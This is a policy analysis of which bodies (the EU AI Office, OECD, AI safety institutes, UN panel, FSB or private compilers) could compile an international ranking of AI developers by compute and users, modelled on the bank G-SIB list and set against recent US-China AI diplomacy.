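Electricity use gives a rough estimate of a whole site's computing capacity. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI implies about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. If a developer reported 500,000 H100-equivalents but its sites drew 1.1 gigawatts, it would need to explain about half of its electricity use. It might have a good explanation, such as older chips that need more power for the same work. Meter readings also can't show which tenant used the chips or whether the chips were used to train a model or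 answer customers.

**Securities filings** are useful because false statements to investors are already illegal. SpaceX's prospectus narrowed the uncertainty about SpaceXAI's capacity. A prospectus from OpenAI or Anthropic would help in a similar way, since it would contain audited revenue and probably the company's largest commitments to buy computing power. OpenAI was preparing for a stock-market listing in August 2026, according to The Business Times.

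Neither revenue nor committed spending translates directly into an indicator. Revenue can double while token volume stays flat if the developer raises its prices, and a commitment to spend billions over five years may be for chips that nobody has built yet. A reviewer could still use the filings to decide what to ask. If a developer's audited cloud costs tripled in a year but its reported capacity rose by a tenth, the home authority should ask to see the invoices.

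## Which body could compile and publish an international ranking

A home authority can check a developer's figures, but another body has to gather them from several countries, calculate the scores and publish the ranking. Two bodies with no legal power over any bank do this for banks. There are at least six candidates to do it for AI, but each lacks something that the bank bodies have.

### How the bank ranking works without a treaty

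The Basel Committee has no formal authority over countries under its charter, and its decisions have no legal force. The FSB has been an association under Swiss law since 2013, but its charter creates no legal rights or obligations either. The ranking works anyway, mostly because of the authority that the members of these bodies already had.

The 2008 crisis spread from failing banks to whole economies, and the following year the G20 created the Financial Stability Board (FSB) to replace the Financial Stability Forum, which, as Portfolio notes, had a narrower remit. The FSB (2025) dates the first group of global systemically important banks to November 2011 and the buckets that set their extra capital requirements to November 2012. Those requirements began to apply in 2016. Even with a recent crisis and a mandate from the G20, it took seven years from the FSB's founding for the requirements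 to become binding.

The members also already had legal power over their own banks. A bank needs a license, and its supervisor can demand to see its books. Once the supervisors agreed on a template in Basel, each could require its banks to use it, often without a new law.

The Bank for International Settlements hosts both the Basel Committee and the FSB. Central banks own it and have trusted it with their business since 1930. The work is also divided. The Basel Committee calculates the scores, the FSB decides on the list in consultation with the Committee and national authorities, and those authorities impose the capital requirements. This means the statisticians don't have to defend the decision to list a bank, and a finance minister who dislikes the result can't easily change how the scores are calculated.

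China joined both bodies in 2009, before the ranking method existed. Yicai Global's *FSB Keeps China's Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets* (2026) reports that five Chinese banks are on the latest list. So China accepts an international ranking of its state-owned companies, at least one whose rules it helped to write.

### Five tests for a compiler

AI has few of these advantages. In most countries a developer needs no license to train or sell a model, no institution has held the industry's secrets for decades, and AI has not yet caused a disaster on the scale of 2008. The bank arrangement suggests five questions to ask of any compiler:

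1. Can it lawfully get the figures, either from companies or from home authorities that can compel them?
2. Do the home countries of the largest developers belong to it, above all the United States and China?
3. Can it keep secrets, and would governments trust it to?
4. Does it have staff who would notice an implausible figure?
5. May it name a company in public if the company or its government objects?

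One body doesn't have to pass all five, since the Basel Committee leaves the naming to the FSB. But some combination of bodies does.

### The European Commission's AI Office

The AI Office has the best legal access of any candidate. Its powers cover every provider that sells a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. It sent its August 2026 requests to companies in the United States, Europe and Asia without asking their governments first. The AI Act also requires it to protect the information it receives, and it has technical staff to read the answers.

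However, its powers concern documentation and risk, so it would probably need a new legal duty before it could collect company-wide totals every year. The Act also authorizes it to list models, not to rank companies. The US government would see a European ranking with duties attached as another European rule for American firms, and President Trump has already threatened tariffs over the EU's digital laws.

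The AI Office fits more naturally into the bank model, where it could collect and check figures as the home authorities do. For most of the major companies, it would be a host authority, because their headquarters are outside the EU. It would therefore be less able to inspect a data center in Texas, but still well placed to count users in Europe.

### The OECD and the Hiroshima questionnaire

The OECD already runs an international reporting form for AI developers. It grew out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries began in 2023. That process produced a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI, and the G7 then worked with the OECD on a way for them to report how they apply it. According to *Overview of the OECD pilot*, on the British government's website, 20 organizations from 10 countries tested a draft between 9 July and 6 September 2024. The OECD launched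 the finished form five months later.

The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* explains that the questions follow the code's 11 actions. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* lists the subjects as risk identification, information security, transparency, governance, content authentication, safety research, and the advancement of human and global interests. Companies answer by describing their practices, and these descriptions can be informative but can't be added or divided as numbers can.

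Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025) names 13 companies that pledged at the launch to take part in the framework. Seven are Japanese and six are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. The list does not include Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer. The first round produced 25 reports, not all of them from developers. Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025) mentions advisory firms, research organizations and educational institutions among the participants.

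The latest revision, version 2.0, followed a pilot that the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026) announced in March. The OECD presented it on 2 June 2026 and encouraged organizations to report by 1 September if they wanted to be included in its next review. The OECD invites yearly updates but doesn't require them. The OECD (2026) describes the revision as a streamlined form with a better interface, which should help small and medium-sized companies in particular. A ranking, by contrast, needs a few very large companies to answer much harder questions.

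Supporters could fairly reply that the hard part is done. Several of the largest American developers already have someone filling in an OECD form, and adding a page with five numbers would take little extra work. The OECD also has long experience with company data through the tax reports that governments exchange under its rules. It tested and launched the Hiroshima form in seven months, and I would be surprised if any other candidate could start faster.

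But participation is voluntary, and the companies with the most to hide can stay away, as some already do. Whether an organization may report depends on its home jurisdiction, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. China is not an OECD member, but it takes part in the organization's tax work, so non-membership need not be a barrier. The OECD is also reluctant to judge companies. It lists those that report but, as CADE notes, states that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certification.

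### The safety institutes and the UN panel

Several governments have set up institutes that test advanced AI models, and in November 2024 ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the EU, launched an international network of these institutes. At the end of 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The institutes employ people who have trained and tested large models, and these people are the most likely to notice when a utilization figure makes no sense.

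AI safety institutes mostly get access because companies agree to it. If the institutes also collected ranking figures that could lead to extra duties for companies, companies might show them less, and safety testing would suffer. The institutes' international network does not include China and has no authority to name companies. It could still write the technical definitions and review unusual figures, roughly as the Basel Committee's working group does for banks.

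The UN has the widest membership. In August 2025 its General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI, whose 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and write a yearly report that summarizes research without prescribing policy. China wants the UN to have the central role in governing AI, a position its foreign ministry repeated in Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). The United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026.

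The AI panel can't demand data from a company, and it has no system for storing trade secrets. But a scientific panel can help with reporting without seeing confidential figures. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, writes the methods that countries use to calculate and report their own greenhouse gas emissions. The AI panel could write similar methods for reporting training compute or tokens, if its members wanted the job and the General Assembly extended its mandate.

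### The FSB itself, and private compilers

The simplest idea is to ask the FSB to publish a second list. The United States and China are both members, it already names companies every November, and it has handled confidential data for years. But its member institutions are financial authorities. The Federal Reserve, for example, can require a bank to report its derivatives but has no general power to make OpenAI report how many chips it rents.

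The FSB's mandate also stops at the financial system, but within that limit it could fairly soon publish a list of the developers on which the world's banks depend most. Its 2024 report on AI and financial stability already counted reliance on a small number of suppliers among the main weaknesses. Its members can ask their own banks about the models they use, so the list would need no reports from developers. It would not cover the developers on which hospitals and power companies depend.

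Private and academic groups can start without anyone's permission, and they already rank or measure developers using public material. They can include Chinese companies without a summit between governments, and no government can veto their results. But they can't compel developers to answer, and few governments would share confidential answers with them.

Official bodies can still use private estimates, as the European Commission did for its supervision fee. A law could provide the legal basis that the fee lacked by naming a private estimate as the fallback for companies that don't report.

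| Candidate | Access to figures | US and China | Secrets | Technical staff | Naming companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Strong for models, doubtful for company totals | Neither is a member, but companies from both sell in the EU | Legal duty to protect them | Yes | Models only |
| OECD | Voluntary answers | US only | Experience with tax reports | More statisticians than AI engineers | Lists participants, doesn't grade them |
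| Network of safety institutes | Mostly by agreement with companies | US only | Depends on each institute | The strongest | No |
| UN scientific panel | None | Both belong to the UN, but the US opposes the panel | No system for company data | Independent experts | No |
| FSB | Through financial authorities only | Both | Long experience | Financial, not AI | Yes, for financial firms |
| Private compiler | Public material and volunteers | Can cover both from outside | Governments would be unlikely to share any | Varies | Yes, without legal effect |

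The FSB comes closest on membership, secrecy and naming, while the AI Office and the safety institutes have what the FSB lacks. They could in theory be combined, but finance ministries would then publish a list based on figures from AI regulators, and in most countries those regulators don't yet have the power to collect them.

### Proposals for a new body

*The AI Power Paradox*, a 2023 *Foreign Affairs* essay by political scientist Ian Bremmer and DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, proposed a "Geotechnology Stability Board" modeled on the FSB. Its main job would be to prevent AI crises or contain them before they spread. It would have the support of national regulators and standard-setting bodies and would deal directly with technology companies.

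The analogy with finance is a good one, but the Financial Stability Board relies on national supervisors who can inspect banks at short notice. A new board for AI would have no figures if its member countries lacked such supervisors. Countries could get more of the data a ranking needs by each giving one national authority the power to collect annual totals from developers, even if nobody founded a board for another five years.

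In 2023, three of OpenAI's leaders suggested that the most powerful AI systems might eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under the agency's safeguards, countries declare their nuclear material and inspectors compare the declarations with their own measurements. This is a far stronger check than a bank supervisor's form, and inspectors could count chips too, since they are physical objects like uranium. But the safeguards rest on treaties, which take a lot of effort to negotiate and may not be necessary if the ranking only aims to show which developers matter most.

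Aviation offers a milder model. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards, countries apply them to their own airlines, and the organization audits the countries. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes a similar body that would certify countries' AI oversight. The advantage for a ranking is that the international body could check whether each national authority does its job while most company secrets stay in the company's home country.

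The aviation comparison also has some support in China. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, suggested safety standards and compulsory incident reports modelled on aviation's at a forum in Hong Kong. He and others at the forum opposed American executives' calls to slow AI down but welcomed cooperation on safety. Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee on AI, wanted restrictions only for systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Reporting alone doesn't slow development, so people with these views might accept a ranking, though they would probably like it less if a high rank brought heavy duties.

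In May 2026 OpenAI backed creating a global AI body led by the United States, with China as a member. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, lists the body's likely tasks as safety benchmarks, shared information about risks, and coordination on high-risk uses. The list does not include a common table of compute and users, though one could fit under shared information.

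The idea at least has the merit of including China, since a body without it would miss a large part of the industry. But China might not join a body that the United States leads, because it prefers the UN and proposed its own World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. OpenAI would also be near the top of any ranking such a body produced, which is a reason to welcome its support but be careful with its advice on the design.

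### What the US–China dialogue has produced

The American and Chinese governments held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, led it. At the end of Xi Jinping's state visit that month, both sides announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are almost identical except that the American one says "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one says "AI".

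Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that, for the next stage, Bessent wanted to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and set up the direct channel. Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

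VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes that understanding. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls for more communication on AI safety and for human control of AI in general.

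United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date of the next round. Neither government appears to have published results from it. The dialogue has produced an agreement to build an incident channel and a spoken understanding about military AI, but apparently no exchange of figures about companies.

The incident channel could still matter for a ranking. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. They would also need a common threshold for notifying each other of incidents, and probably technical staff to run the channel. An office that receives incident reports from every large developer in a country would have most of what a home authority needs, and could later ask the same companies for five annual totals.

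The dispute over chips is a serious obstacle, though. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips, including in foreign data centers where Chinese companies can rent them. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the disputes over AI chips and export controls as unresolved.

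Under the draft template, developers would report chips by type and leases by tenant. A Chinese developer that did so honestly might show American officials where chips are getting past their export controls. China's home authority could convert the chips to H100-equivalents itself and pass on only the total, but then nobody abroad could check the conversion. The risk of disclosure seems a harder problem than the name of the dialogue or the choice of secretariat, because it gives a company a reason to underreport even if its government wants to cooperate.

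Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told a panel that the September summit's limited results may be close to the most the US-China relationship allows. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". But the US Treasury and China's finance ministry already sit together in the FSB, and the Treasury leads the American side of the AI dialogue, so the people involved are familiar with this kind of ranking.

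### Three routes to a list

The most complete option is one global body, with the United States and China as members and reports from every large developer. It would have the best denominators and the best view of risks that cross borders. It would need a mandate, like the one the G20 gave the Financial Stability Board after a crisis. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026, but the announced topic was tariffs. Judging by the experience with banks, a global body could take most of a decade, and one large member could block it.

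A group of willing countries could start sooner. Its members would collect reports from domestic developers and from foreign developers that sell in their markets, and a compiler would estimate figures for the rest. For example, if developers A, B and C report 50, 30 and 20 units of computing and D doesn't report, the compiler might estimate that D has between 20 and 50.

| Developer | Share if D has 20 units | Share if D has 50 units |
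|---|---|---|
| A | 42% | 33% |
| B | 25% | 20% |
| C | 17% | 13% |
| D | 17% | 33% |

The guess about D doesn't affect the order of A, B and C or the ratios between them. But if extra duties began at a 23% share, B's duties would depend on that guess, and B's lawyers would have a strong reason to argue that D is very large.

The club could deal with this by using two estimates of D's figure. It would put the middle of D's range, 35 units, in the denominator, which would give B a share of 22% whatever D does. It would use the top of the range for D's own score, so D would get 37% and could lower that only by reporting. The shares would then add up to 111%, which is untidy but harmless. B could still complain, because its share would be close to the threshold.

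The third route is for each country to publish its own list on a shared template. Banking has something similar below its global list. Portfolio mentions that some countries set extra capital requirements for banks that matter mainly at home. An AI version would need no international secretariat and no exchange of secrets. Each country could measure what it cares about most, such as which developer its hospitals rely on most.

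If every country also published exact figures for the main indicators, anyone could add them up and calculate a world ranking. The most attractive feature of this route is that governments would have to agree only to the form, not to the ranking. National AI lists would, however, need a common date as well as a common template. The bank exercise allows different reporting dates, with Canadian figures from October and Japanese ones from the following March, but an AI developer that triples its capacity every year would look about 32% larger in March than in the previous December.

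Governments would also need a rule for which country collects which data. The home country should collect data on capacity and training work once for the whole group, while each country where the developer has customers should collect data on users and dependence. Otherwise, thirty countries would each report OpenAI's chips, and adding up the national figures would count the same chips thirty times. A government could also be lenient with its national champion, and without a common compiler, only outsiders could notice.

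These routes can follow one another. National lists would build up the national authorities that a club needs, and a club would give a later global body a working method. This sequence risks presenting China with a finished template it had no part in writing, which is not how it joined the bank ranking. Inviting Chinese experts to comment on the definitions early would take little effort, even if no Chinese company reported for years.

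### What a list without American or Chinese reports is worth

Without the United States, the capacity indicator would suffer most. American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so the compiling body would have few supplier records to check reports against. It could still require reports from American developers that sell in its members' markets, as the EU already does for individual models.

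Dependence on a developer is the indicator least affected by missing government cooperation or global data, because customers report it. A European health ministry can ask its hospitals which developer they rely on, without permission from the Chinese government or a figure for the world's total supply of chips.

| Missing reports | What remains useful | What the list loses |
|---|---|---|
| China only | Order of the other developers, their users, and customers' dependence outside China | Reliable world shares, and dependence inside China |
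| United States only | Users and dependence in participating countries, plus figures that American developers must file to sell there | Checks on American data centers and cloud contracts, and most figures on use inside the United States |
| Both | Customers' dependence in participating countries, with outside estimates of computing | Any strong claim to rank developers worldwide |

Without Chinese reports, the list could still fairly be called a ranking of developers that serve the participating countries, and regulators there could attach duties to it. Without American reports, the same would hold only for indicators that can be obtained from customers or under local law. Without either, the list would be less like the G-SIB list and more like a record of which developers local users depend on, though a hospital deciding whether to sign a second contract might find that record more useful.
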